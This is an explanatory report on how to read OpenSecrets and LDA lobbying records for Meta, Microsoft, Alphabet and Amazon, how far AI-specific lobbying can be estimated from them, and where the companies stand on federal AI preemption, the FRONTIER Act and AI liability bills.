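# AI lobbying by Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon in OpenSecrets records

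## How to find each company's lobbying total

Lobbying is paid work to influence the decisions of lawmakers and government officials. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995 requires those who lobby at the federal level to register with Congress and report on their work every quarter. Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon all file regularly. All four had large Washington operations before chatbots made AI a subject for legislation, and their reports now list AI alongside older concerns such as taxes, trade and privacy.

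OpenSecrets is a Washington nonprofit that turns these reports into a searchable database, alongside its data on campaign money. It was formed by a merger in 2021, and older sources call it the Center for Responsive Politics. According to Sunlight Foundation's *Lobbying Methodology*, OpenSecrets staff clean the Senate's data and standardise the names of people and organisations, so that one company does not appear under several spellings. *Federal lobbying set new record in 2024* (Scholtens, 2025) gives OpenSecrets' count of federal lobbying spending that year as a record $4.4 billion. The biggest spender, the National Association of Realtors, spent $86.3 million.

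The original reports are also public in Congress's database. Checking them is useful for these four companies because published totals for the same company and year can differ by millions of dollars.

### What a quarterly report contains

Every filer uses the same form, the LD-2. Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, is a typical in-house report, one that a company files on its own lobbying. Amazon.com Services LLC is both the registrant (whoever files) and the client (whoever the lobbying is for). The report gives one sum for the whole quarter, $4,590,000, which is a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000.

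The rest of the report, most of its 24 printed pages, covers the subjects lobbied on. Each subject has an issue code from a fixed list, such as TAX for taxation or TRD for trade, and Amazon used more than a dozen. Under each code, the company describes the issues in its own words, often with bill numbers, and lists the chambers and agencies it contacted and the lobbyists who did the work. Meta's *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed in July of that year, has ten codes. One of its issue descriptions is a single line on renewable energy policy, and another covers a dozen bills and many topics. The reports don't give an amount for each code, so the money cannot be split by subject.

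A company's total is reliable only if its quarterly reports are accurate and complete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits compliance for Congress every year, checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports for *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). It estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports, and that about 2% of those were off by $10,000 or more. This suggests that the bookkeeping is mostly sound, but GAO's mandate does not include testing whether a report covers everything a filer did. The sample also includes all kinds of filers, most of them far smaller than Amazon.

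### What the sum covers and what it leaves out

The in-house lobbying amount a company reports covers more than its lobbyists' salaries. Akin Gump's *New Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009), a law firm's note to clients, lists staff pay, office overhead and payments to lobbying firms. Crowell & Moring's *Revised Lobbying Disclosure Guidance Now In Effect* (2010) adds that companies must include the share of their trade association dues that pays for lobbying.

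Trade associations also file lobbying reports, so under the rule on dues, anyone who adds company and association totals together probably counts some money twice. The political reform group Issue One adds them together in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), which gives a total of $41.8 million for eleven companies and their leading associations in the first half of 2026. Its figures for single companies do not have this problem.

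The LDA's definitions exclude lobbying of state governments, public relations, and campaigns that urge voters to contact Congress. They also exclude much advice from people who never register. According to GAO, a lobbyist is someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A consultant who plans the strategy but leaves the contacts to others can therefore stay unregistered. Lobbying totals also exclude election spending, such as the "tens of millions of dollars" that Meta had pledged to two new super PACs, according to *As Big Tech Gears Up for the 2026 Midterms* (Minkin, 2025). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

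On line 14 of the form, the filer also picks one of three accounting methods, which don't all count the same activities as lobbying. Method A uses the LDA's definitions. Methods B and C let a filer reuse figures prepared under the tax code. B is for nonprofits, and C is for businesses, which can't deduct lobbying costs and so have to calculate them anyway. The tax definitions include lobbying on state legislation and, as the law firm Wiley's newsletter *Congress Updates LDA Guidance* (2010) points out, grassroots campaigns. But within the executive branch, they count contacts with only the most senior officials.

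Two companies with identical operations could therefore report different sums if one ticks method A on line 14 and the other ticks method C. A reader should compare that line on the companies' in-house reports before drawing conclusions from a gap between two of the four. The machine-readable version of each filing records the method in the "expenses_method" field. Even when the methods match, the sums may not be comparable, because some filers wrongly include money for state lobbying or other legal work, according to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom with its own lobbying database.

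### From quarterly reports to a yearly total

OpenSecrets shows a yearly total on each company's page. To check it, or to work out a total for a year still in progress, a reader can go back to the filings:

1. Find the in-house reports, where registrant and client are the same. The names to search for are legal ones, such as Amazon.com Services LLC, Google Client Services LLC and Microsoft Corporation.
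2. Take one report for each quarter and add the four sums. (Before 2008 filers reported twice a year, so two reports make a year.)
3. If the company has amended a report, keep the latest version and drop the earlier one. A tick in line 9 marks an amendment.
4. Leave out the outside-firm reports, in which hired lobbying firms give their income from a client.

People most often go wrong in the last step, by adding outside firms' fees to the company's in-house total. Off Hill Strategies' *Lobbying Report*, for example, lists Google Client Services LLC as its client. The fee looks like extra spending by Google, but Google's in-house total should already include it. These errors can add up when a company hires many firms. Meta retained more than 40 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1, a site that summarises filings.

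Amazon's quarterly lobbying figures for 2025, for example, add up to about $17.77 million. Legis1's *Amazon Corporate LLC Shells Out $4.33 Million* gives $4.33 million for the first quarter, and Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) gives $4.5 million for the second. Quiver Quantitative, which republishes filing data, lists $4.35 million for the third, and Amazon's own report lists $4.59 million for the fourth. The usual published total is $17.89 million, which is roughly $120,000 higher, more than rounding can explain. An amended report or a small second Amazon entity would explain the difference.

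Researchers who want data on many companies at once can download OpenSecrets' bulk data, but that file holds every report, including outdated versions and those of outside firms. In a forum thread, *Lobbying Data (Bulk) vs Web*, a user signing as dshin (2018) reported that the bulk file gave $5,791,731 and 33 lobbyists for the drug company Merck in 1998, while the website gave $5,000,000 and 12. Dan Auble, a senior researcher at OpenSecrets, replied that spending totals should include only records where "ind" is "y", and lobbyist counts only those where "use" is "y". He wrote that these filters remove reports that filers later amended and avoid counting the same money in both the client's own filing and the lobbying firm's. The user applied both filters and got the website's spending figure.

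In another thread, *Income vs Expenses*, started by Bach (2025), Auble explained that OpenSecrets combines lobbying firms' income and their clients' expenses in a single "Amount" field. The "isfirm" field contains a "Y" if a lobbying firm filed the report. Readers can use it to find what a company paid its outside firms, as long as they don't add the result back to the in-house total.

### Google and Alphabet

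Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Google spent $2.9 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports $4.13 million for Alphabet in the same quarter, based on Issue One's analysis. Both figures can be right because Alphabet files through its subsidiaries.

The Axios number covers only one registrant, Google Client Services LLC. Quiver Quantitative gives the exact sum as $2,860,000. Most of the rest comes from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, which files its own reports. LegiList's *Waymo LLC* shows $930,000 for the quarter. The two amounts add up to $3.79 million, which leaves $340,000 of the total.

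The 2025 figures leave a similar remainder. Google's four quarters were about $3 million (Axios), $3.17 million (Quiver Quantitative), $3.6 million (Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*) and $3.35 million (Quiver Quantitative). Allowing for rounding, they add up to the $13.10 million that *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) lists under "Alphabet", citing Bloomberg. Waymo adds $2.22 million. But Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* gives $16.62 million for Alphabet, which is some $1.3 million more than Google and Waymo combined, or about $325,000 a quarter. An amount that steady looks more like spending by other Alphabet units than a mistake. Some of it may come from units with no lobbyists of their own. An outside firm's report is the only record of those units' lobbying, so it does belong in the total.

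Which figure to use depends on the question. Every Waymo filing that LegiList lists concerns transportation, so leaving Waymo out makes little difference to someone interested in Google's chatbots and cloud services. Someone comparing whole corporations needs the Alphabet figure, and should then include the other companies' subsidiaries too. This affects Microsoft, whose 2025 total is $9.36 million according to Bloomberg and $10.1 million according to Issue One. For the third quarter alone, Legis1 lists $2.02 million for Microsoft Corporation's in-house lobbying. Issue One's running total was $5.2 million by June (Minkin, *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*) and $7.5 million by September, which implies about $2.3 million for the quarter. The most likely reason for the difference is again a subsidiary that files separately.

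Subsidiaries can also change what a company has to report. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Google 'Shell Game' Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*, Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a new subsidiary, Google Client Services, in early 2020. Until then, Google's reported totals had included senior executives' lobbying time, as most companies' totals do. After the move, the main company had no one above the 20% threshold and stopped registering. The executives did not work for the subsidiary, so their time dropped out of the reports. The reported total fell from $2.74 million in the last quarter of 2019 to $1.8 million in the first quarter of 2020.

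Google told the group that the subsidiary was "a technical change" consistent with the law and other companies' practice, and that the pandemic and a reorganisation had also lowered its numbers. William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited a manual on the LDA, thinks the act does not permit the arrangement and that Google should file one consolidated report. The Tech Transparency Project calculates that a hypothetical week of lobbying by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have added at least $4.3 million to the company's 2022 total, because a share of his stock awards counts as pay. Google has not said how much executive lobbying goes unreported. But $4.3 million is a third of what Google Client Services reported for all of 2025, which is a good reason not to treat Google's lower rank as proof that it lobbies less.

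### The totals and the ranking

The table gives the totals in millions of dollars. The 2025 totals come from Bloomberg and Issue One. Most of the 2024 totals are approximations calculated from percentage changes that Issue One published, but Google's comes directly from the Tech Transparency Project. For 2026, Amazon's first quarter comes from Quiver Quantitative, the second quarter from Issue One, and Meta's third quarter from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Readers can find the totals for 2022 and 2023, and any shown as a dash, by following the four steps above.

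| Period | Meta | Amazon | Google Client Services | Alphabet as a whole | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 24.3 | – | 12.3 | about 14.8 | about 10.3 |
| 2025 | 26.29 | 17.89 | 13.10 | 16.62 | 9.36 or 10.1 |
| 2026, 1st quarter | 7.1 | 4.38 | 2.86 | 4.13 | – |
| 2026, 2nd quarter | nearly 6 | – | – | 5.3 | about 3 |
| 2026, 3rd quarter | 5.9 | – | – | – | – |

The companies' ranking by lobbying spending had changed once before 2023. Google spent $21.2 million on lobbying in 2018, more than any other US corporation, and had ranked first in three of the years from 2012 to 2018. In 2020 it reported $7.5 million and was out of the top 20, and press attention moved to Facebook and Amazon.

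Meta has moved ahead of the other three companies since 2023. In 2025 it spent more on lobbying than in any year since it first hired federal lobbyists in 2009, and more than any other company in any industry. Amazon ranked second among the four, Alphabet third and Microsoft fourth, whichever figure one uses for Alphabet. Alphabet may have outspent Amazon in the second quarter of 2026, when it spent $5.3 million. Amazon spent between $4.3 million and $4.6 million in every quarter from the start of 2025 to March 2026, so it would have needed a large increase to match that.

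Some web pages list the 2025 totals as 2024 totals. PowerMap (2026) does this for all four companies, giving $26.29 million for Meta in "2024". Its figures for earlier years are also unreliable, as the same page gives $19.2 million for Meta in 2023 and another PowerMap page gives $22.4 million. Meta's quarterly figures show that the $26.29 million belongs to 2025. Axios reported $8 million, $5.8 million and $5.8 million for the first three quarters of that year, and $6.5 million for the fourth in *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again*. These add up to $26.1 million, which matches the published 2025 total after allowing for rounding and is nearly $2 million more than the 2024 total.

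## How much of the lobbying concerns AI

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, partly on AI. Nobody outside the company knows how much went to AI, because lobbying reports don't contain enough information to work it out. Researchers use three substitute measures. OpenSecrets counts the organisations that mention AI in their reports. Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, adds up the fees of lobbying firms whose reports mention AI. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, counts the lobbyists who work on AI.

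### Why no AI total exists

One lobbying firm's report for Microsoft shows why spending on AI is hard to isolate. Elevate Government Affairs (2025) reported $50,000 from Microsoft for the first quarter of 2025, a single sum covering nine issue codes. The descriptions for telecommunications, consumer issues, science and labor mention AI, while the other five cover unrelated subjects, including high-speed rail. Even the telecommunications description lists AI alongside warrants, data privacy and broadband mapping.

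*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), Public Citizen's study of lobbying data from 2020 to 2025, found that organisations lobbying on AI chose a broader issue code and mentioned AI in the free text. Anyone working with later reports should first check the current list of codes, in case Congress has added one for AI. A new code would make the reports easier to find, but it would not show how much was spent on AI lobbying, because filers don't report amounts by code.

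OpenSecrets can't put a figure on tax lobbying either, even though taxes have their own code. Bach also asked in her forum thread whether adding up the amounts on reports with the code TAX would show how much a client had spent lobbying on that issue. Dan Auble of OpenSecrets answered on 29 January 2025 that nobody can calculate an accurate dollar amount for any issue, because most reports list several issues without showing how much of the money belongs to each. He added that outside firms' fees are double counted. The "ind" filter corrects the double counting, he wrote, but doesn't show how the money is divided among issues.

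The issue descriptions don't help much with the first problem. cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant* examines another outside-firm report for Microsoft, which paid West Front Strategies $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024. The report lists AI alongside cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy and government surveillance. As cainhillier points out, a reader can't tell which of these the lobbyists discussed thoroughly and which they barely touched on.

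### OpenSecrets' count of organisations

According to *AI Lobby Expands* (2024), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, OpenSecrets searches lobbying reports for the words "AI" and "artificial intelligence", then counts the organisations that the lobbying was for. A company whose 24-page report mentions AI once counts the same as a start-up that lobbies only on AI.

OpenSecrets counted 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up by more than 190% from 2022, according to a 2024 Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That puts the 2022 count at about 158. The story also gives a count of 462 for 2024 and describes this as slight growth, but it came out before that year's November election, so it compares part of a year with a whole one. *AI Lobby Expands* reports that the count had passed 550 by the middle of 2024. The count rises as each quarter's reports come in, because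 an organisation is added when it first mentions AI that year.

PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* cites a count of more than 500 organisations that the Financial Times published in July 2025. The same caution applies to the apparent fall from the year before, because only two quarters of 2025 had ended by then.

Counts for a finished year can differ too. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024) cites a February 2024 news headline that gave the rise from 2022 to 2023 as 185%. From 158 organisations in 2022, that rise gives about 450 for 2023, ten fewer than the later figure. Late and amended reports are the most likely explanation, as reports for the last quarter of 2023 were not due until January. It therefore helps to give the date of a count as well as the year it covers.

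The search terms affect the figures much more than the date does. For its 2024 study, Public Citizen also searched for autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and related subjects, and found 566 organisations for 2023. Tanglis and O'Grady then added data centers to the search, which raised the figures for earlier years again.

| Year | OpenSecrets | Public Citizen's 2024 study | Public Citizen's 2026 study |
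|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 158 | 272 | just over 300 |
| 2023 | about 450, later 460 | 566 | – |
| 2024 | 462 early on, over 550 by mid-year | – | – |
| 2025 | – | – | more than 1,000 |

The growth rate also depends on the search terms. From 2022 to 2023, OpenSecrets' count nearly tripled, while the count in Public Citizen's 2024 study roughly doubled. Public Citizen's wider search probably picks up organisations that were already lobbying on self-driving cars or facial recognition before chatbots arrived, so its count starts higher.

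Every word search misses some relevant lobbying and catches some that has nothing to do with AI. The West Front report had two further sections, one on antitrust and one on patent bills. cainhillier thinks both are almost certainly relevant to AI, but neither mentions it. Adding "antitrust" to the search terms would bring in many unrelated reports. cainhillier also searched for lobbying on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, but nearly all the results from before mid-2025 were about financial institutions.

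The organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on lobbying on all subjects that year, according to Public Citizen's summary of the OpenSecrets findings. The American Medical Association, for example, spent $21.2 million, and *AI Lobby Expands* considers AI only a small part of that.

### Bloomberg Government's total of lobbying fees

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) gives a much smaller sum, almost $130 million for 2025, and names Microsoft, Meta and Google as the leading spenders. Its reporters searched reports from outside lobbying firms for 33 keywords and added up the income on every report that matched. The keywords include obvious choices such as "machine learning" and "LLM", but also terms only loosely related to AI, such as "big data", "internet of things", "robotics" and "smart glasses".

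The full amount of a matching report counts toward the total, so all $50,000 that Microsoft paid Elevate would be included, even though the report also covers high-speed rail. Bloomberg Government notes in its methodology that the amounts may not be fully attributable to AI. In an extreme case, its earlier article, *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), ties 100% of Jeffries Strategies' lobbying revenue to AI. The small firm, run by a former Google lawyer, had four clients in the analysis (Google, Amazon, Meta and Uber), and all of them had AI policy issues.

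The total also leaves out in-house reports, which is the more serious flaw for the four companies. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, of which more than $772,000 went to outside firms for lobbying that included AI. The total therefore omits about two-thirds of Microsoft's lobbying spending, whether or not it concerned AI.

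Under this method, Coretsu, a little-known start-up that wants to sell AI tools to the government, ranked second behind Microsoft, with $610,000 paid to five firms. Meta's total can't have been higher than that, although it spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the same quarter. The method understates the lobbying of any company that does most of it with its own staff.

The figures from different Bloomberg articles aren't consistent either. Oprysko reports more than $53 million for all clients in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But Bloomberg Government had called a lower figure, $37.2 million for the last quarter of 2025, a record. Both can't be right under the same method, so the analysts may have changed their keywords or matching between the articles. It is safer not to combine the figures into one series.

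Some of the growth may come from lobbyists relabeling existing work as AI lobbying. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that anyone who used to lobby on tech policy has probably rebranded as an AI lobbyist. If a firm adds "AI" to its description of work it was already doing, its whole fee counts toward the AI total.

### Public Citizen's count of lobbyists

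Counting people avoids the problem with in-house reports, because staff and hired lobbyists are both listed by name. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI issues at least once in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Their search also included autonomous vehicles, data centers and a few other terms such as "facial recognition", but 90% of the lobbyists matched on AI itself.

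Microsoft had 63 of these lobbyists, Meta 55, Amazon 48 and Google 45. (Google's number includes Waymo.) Only the US Chamber of Commerce, with 91, had more than Microsoft.

These people often lobby on many other matters too. Meta's in-house report for the first quarter of 2025 lists 14 lobbyists under the one issue code that mentions AI, and the same 14 under trade, civil rights and visas for high-tech workers. All 14 would count as AI lobbyists, though the report doesn't show which of them discussed AI. The method therefore produces higher counts for companies that list a large team under every code. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 AI lobbyists in 2025 by this method, three more than Amazon.

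The headline numbers in Public Citizen's two studies are not directly comparable. The 2024 study's figure of more than 3,400 lobbyists for 2023 counts a person once for each client, while the 2026 study's figures count individuals. By the 2026 study's count, the number rose from 2,210 in 2023 to 3,570 in 2025, an increase of more than 60%.

### Was AI already in the reports before 2023?

The four companies may have been lobbying on AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Public Citizen found that about 1,300 people lobbied on AI issues in each year from 2020 to 2022. It also found that more than 330 of the organisations that OpenSecrets counted as lobbying on AI in 2023 had not done so the year before.

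Meta was lobbying on AI by 2020, when it was still called Facebook. Its in-house reports for the third and fourth quarters of that year both mention AI under two issue codes. Under science, the company listed "Continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence" and a House resolution on guidelines for developing AI ethically. Under intelligence, it listed "Issues related to AI" and a Senate bill to set up a task force on a national AI research resource.

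Meta's reports contained less about AI by early 2025. Meta used neither of those codes in its first-quarter report. The phrase about continued conversations now appears unchanged under the code for the computer industry, between manipulated media and the law on platforms' liability for users' posts. No bill in the report has AI in its title.

Meta was already lobbying on AI, but a later report names many more specific bills. Quiver Quantitative lists this report at $7,080,000, which matches the figure for the first quarter of 2026. The AI bills it names include the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the RISE Act and the SANDBOX Act. OpenSecrets' method would not pick up this change, because it counts Meta as one organisation in 2020, 2025 and 2026 alike.

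The same check on Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon requires two in-house reports for each, one from 2022 or earlier and one recent. Public Citizen's numbers for individual companies go back only to 2023, but they suggest that the four companies' AI lobbying grew at different rates. Microsoft had 60 AI lobbyists in 2023, almost as many as in 2025, while Amazon went from 35 to 48. Meta and Google were not in the top ten for 2023, so each had at most 29 that year, compared with 55 and 45 in 2025. Some of Google's growth could come from the wider search terms, or from the later study combining Waymo with Google.

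### Working out the limits for one Meta quarter

Nobody can calculate how much a company spent on AI lobbying, so readers can only set limits on the amount. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 is a simple example, with ten issue codes and one mention of AI. Axios put Meta's lobbying spending for that quarter at $8 million.

The upper limit is the whole $8 million, which would be right only if Meta had lobbied on nothing but AI. The lower limit is close to zero, as a single conversation would be enough to justify the mention. Anything in between needs an assumption about how Meta divided its effort, and the answer depends almost entirely on which assumption one picks:

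| Assumption | Amount for AI |
|---|---|
| All the money went on AI | $8 million |
| Each lobbyist listed under a code counts equally | about $1 million |
| Each of the ten codes gets an equal share | $800,000 |
| Each code gets an equal share, and so does each of the 20 items under the computer industry code | $40,000 |

The first three rows count all lobbying under the computer industry code as AI lobbying, although the description also covers child safety, encryption and data breaches. The last row corrects for that, but it assumes that Meta lobbied as much on AI as on each of the other 19 items.

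Some websites publish even splits with little warning. Congress.wiki's *Meta Platforms Inc and Various Subsidiaries* ranks the company's issues by dividing the amount on each report evenly among them, but the result depends on how the report is laid out. If Meta had kept its 2020 arrangement and mentioned AI under separate science and intelligence codes, AI would have had two of twelve codes, and its share would have risen from $800,000 to $1.3 million with no change in the lobbying itself. Elevate's report for Microsoft mentions AI under four of nine codes, so an even split gives AI about $22,000 of the $50,000, or 44%. Meta's share by the same method is 10%, but the gap may only mean that Elevate repeats itself more.

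An even split can also miss AI lobbying listed under other issues. Meta's report lists export rules for emerging technology under trade, and renewable energy under environment. Either could concern AI, through the chips that models run on or the electricity that data centers use. The $8 million should include fees to outside firms, which describe their work in their own reports.

Even the upper limit can change. One Quiver Quantitative post lists $5,960,000 for Meta in the second quarter of 2025, and another lists $5,770,000. The two figures probably come from an original report and an amended one.

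## What the companies want from federal AI bills and liability rules

Lobbying reports list many of the bills a company worked on, but companies don't have to say on the form whether they supported or opposed them. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026, for example, lists the AI Whistleblower Protection Act but doesn't show whether Meta wanted Congress to pass, change or drop it. Readers have to find a company's position elsewhere, such as in hearing testimony, letters to Congress, formal comments to an agency or the company's website.

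### From a bill number to a position

Microsoft's in-house report for the second quarter of 2025 lists "HR. 2385, CREATE AI Act" under the code for the computer industry, without further detail. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) describes a bill that would set up a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource to give more researchers access to computing power and datasets.

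*Booker, Heinrich, Young, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill*, a press release from Senator Cory Booker's office, names Microsoft as a supporter of the bill. It quotes Fred Humphries, who runs the company's US government affairs, thanking the sponsors and saying the resource would widen access to computing and promote innovation. Humphries is also one of the 12 lobbyists the 2025 report lists for issues under the computer industry code.

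However, the press release is about the 2023 version of the bill. Bills that don't pass expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and sponsors often reintroduce them with changes and a new number. The 2023 and 2025 versions have the same purpose, so Microsoft probably supported both, but confirming that would require a statement about H.R. 2385 itself.

Bill numbers in the reports can also be out of date, so it is safer to search by name as well. The same Microsoft report lists the NO FAKES Act, on digital replicas of people, as S. 4875, its number in the previous Congress. Microsoft's report for the second quarter of 2026 has the current number, S. 1367.

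The 2026 report no longer names the CREATE AI Act, but Microsoft may still have lobbied on it, since a new entry, "AI Legislation", could cover that or any other AI bill. Microsoft has long used broad entries. One of them, "Issues related to Artificial Intelligence (AI), including Facial Recognition", appears unchanged in both of these reports and in a Microsoft report signed in April 2023.

### Preemption from 2025 to the White House framework

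In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Google and Meta are both on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, while Microsoft and Amazon are not. The list has no description of what its 41 entries support, but it is most likely the ban, since the committee wrote the Senate's version. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for all four companies were urging senators to pass the ban. The evidence of support is therefore stronger for Google and Meta, but none of it is a statement by the companies themselves.

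Meta has also spoken well of California's SB 53, which sets basic transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. In the *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025), from Representative Matsui's office, lawmakers who opposed preemption cited Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as agreeing that SB 53 was the right direction. This doesn't have to contradict support for a ban on state AI laws, since a company can accept a fairly light state law and still prefer a single federal one.

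The lawmakers wrote the letter in November 2025, when Republicans were trying for a second time to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That attempt also failed. On 11 December, President Trump then signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

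On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, welcomed the framework's urgency that day but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge".

A trade group's statement is a compromise among its members, so readers can't infer any one member's view from it. The best sources for Meta's, Microsoft's, Google's or Amazon's view of the order or the framework are the company's policy blog and letters it signed under its own name.

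Press reports also link Google to the later lobbying. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes a trip to Austin by a dozen congressional aides, some of whom worked for members with leading roles on AI. The aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies that, according to Shaw, were lobbying Congress to preempt state AI rules.

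### The FRONTIER Act

The main preemption bill now before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It grew out of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Representative Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, with each tier also taking on the duties of those below it:

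| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, such a model | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in three years | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending in three years | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to check the safety measures |

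All four companies have revenue far above $5 billion, and their AI spending almost certainly passes the top threshold too, so each would be in the top tier if it has trained a large enough model. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Ignoring the order could bring fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

In return, developers would have been free of new state rules on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The clause targeted California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI, protected minors and enforced their general laws.

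That trade may no longer be available. On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill in which the federal rules are only a minimum, or "floor", so stricter state laws would remain in force. By 29 November she had not released the full text. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action since the House referred the bill to two committees in July. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill.

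The trade association TechNet welcomed the broader draft in June as a step toward clear national rules. In its July statement on the FRONTIER Act, TechNet called that earlier draft "a constructive starting point" and said the country needs a federal framework for evaluating national security risks. Both statements came before the change to a floor, so they don't show whether TechNet would accept one.

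### The arguments over a single national rule

The companies' side argues that a developer usually builds one model for the whole country. If states set conflicting requirements, the developer has to make different versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere, which lets one state set policy for the other 49. Large companies can afford the lawyers, but start-ups may not be able to. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law.

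Another argument for federal rules is that states have little ability to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, while the federal government has intelligence agencies and national laboratories. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Trahan praising the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on".

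CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of this to be extra tax revenue, because companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is better evidence of what the industry believes is at stake than of what Congress could expect to save.

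Critics reply that the states are the ones writing the rules. Congress tried twice in 2025 to block state AI laws without putting a comprehensive federal law in their place. Such a ban, they say, removes existing protections and leaves only the promise of federal ones. They add that states can respond to new risks faster than Congress, and that Congress and other states can learn from their laws. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Quartz that in their AI lobbying the companies are "replaying what they did with social media."

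Another objection, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), is that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If EPIC is right, the December order can't replace a bill, and the companies can only get what they want from Congress.

Some critics would accept a federal law but object to broad preemption of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework for advanced AI so far, but thinks its preemption is so sweeping that passing it as written would do more harm than good. This objection is harder for the companies to answer than a general defense of states' rights because it accepts the case for national rules. If the federal rules turn out too weak, preemption would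 stop states from strengthening them.

Most of the 131 state laws the industry cites would probably have survived even the original FRONTIER Act, which preempted only rules on catastrophic risk. The cost of complying with all 131 therefore supports something like the 2025 ban, not the narrower bill. The "patchwork" of rules on catastrophic risk consists mainly of the three state laws that Trahan's office named.

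### Who should pay when AI causes harm?

The FRONTIER Act would fine companies that break its rules, but the fines wouldn't compensate people who get hurt. Liability law determines who must compensate them. Suppose a clinic uses a company's model in a chatbot for patients, and a patient follows its bad advice and is harmed. The patient might sue the developer, which trained the model, or the deployer, which is the clinic. Either might argue that the patient, as the user, ignored a warning. All four companies are both developers and deployers, and three also sell AI to other businesses through their cloud services.

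Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would treat AI systems as products, so people could sue a developer for a defective design or for failing to warn them of a danger. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would do nearly the opposite, protecting developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical details about the model. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists the bill, but the listing alone doesn't show that Meta supports it.

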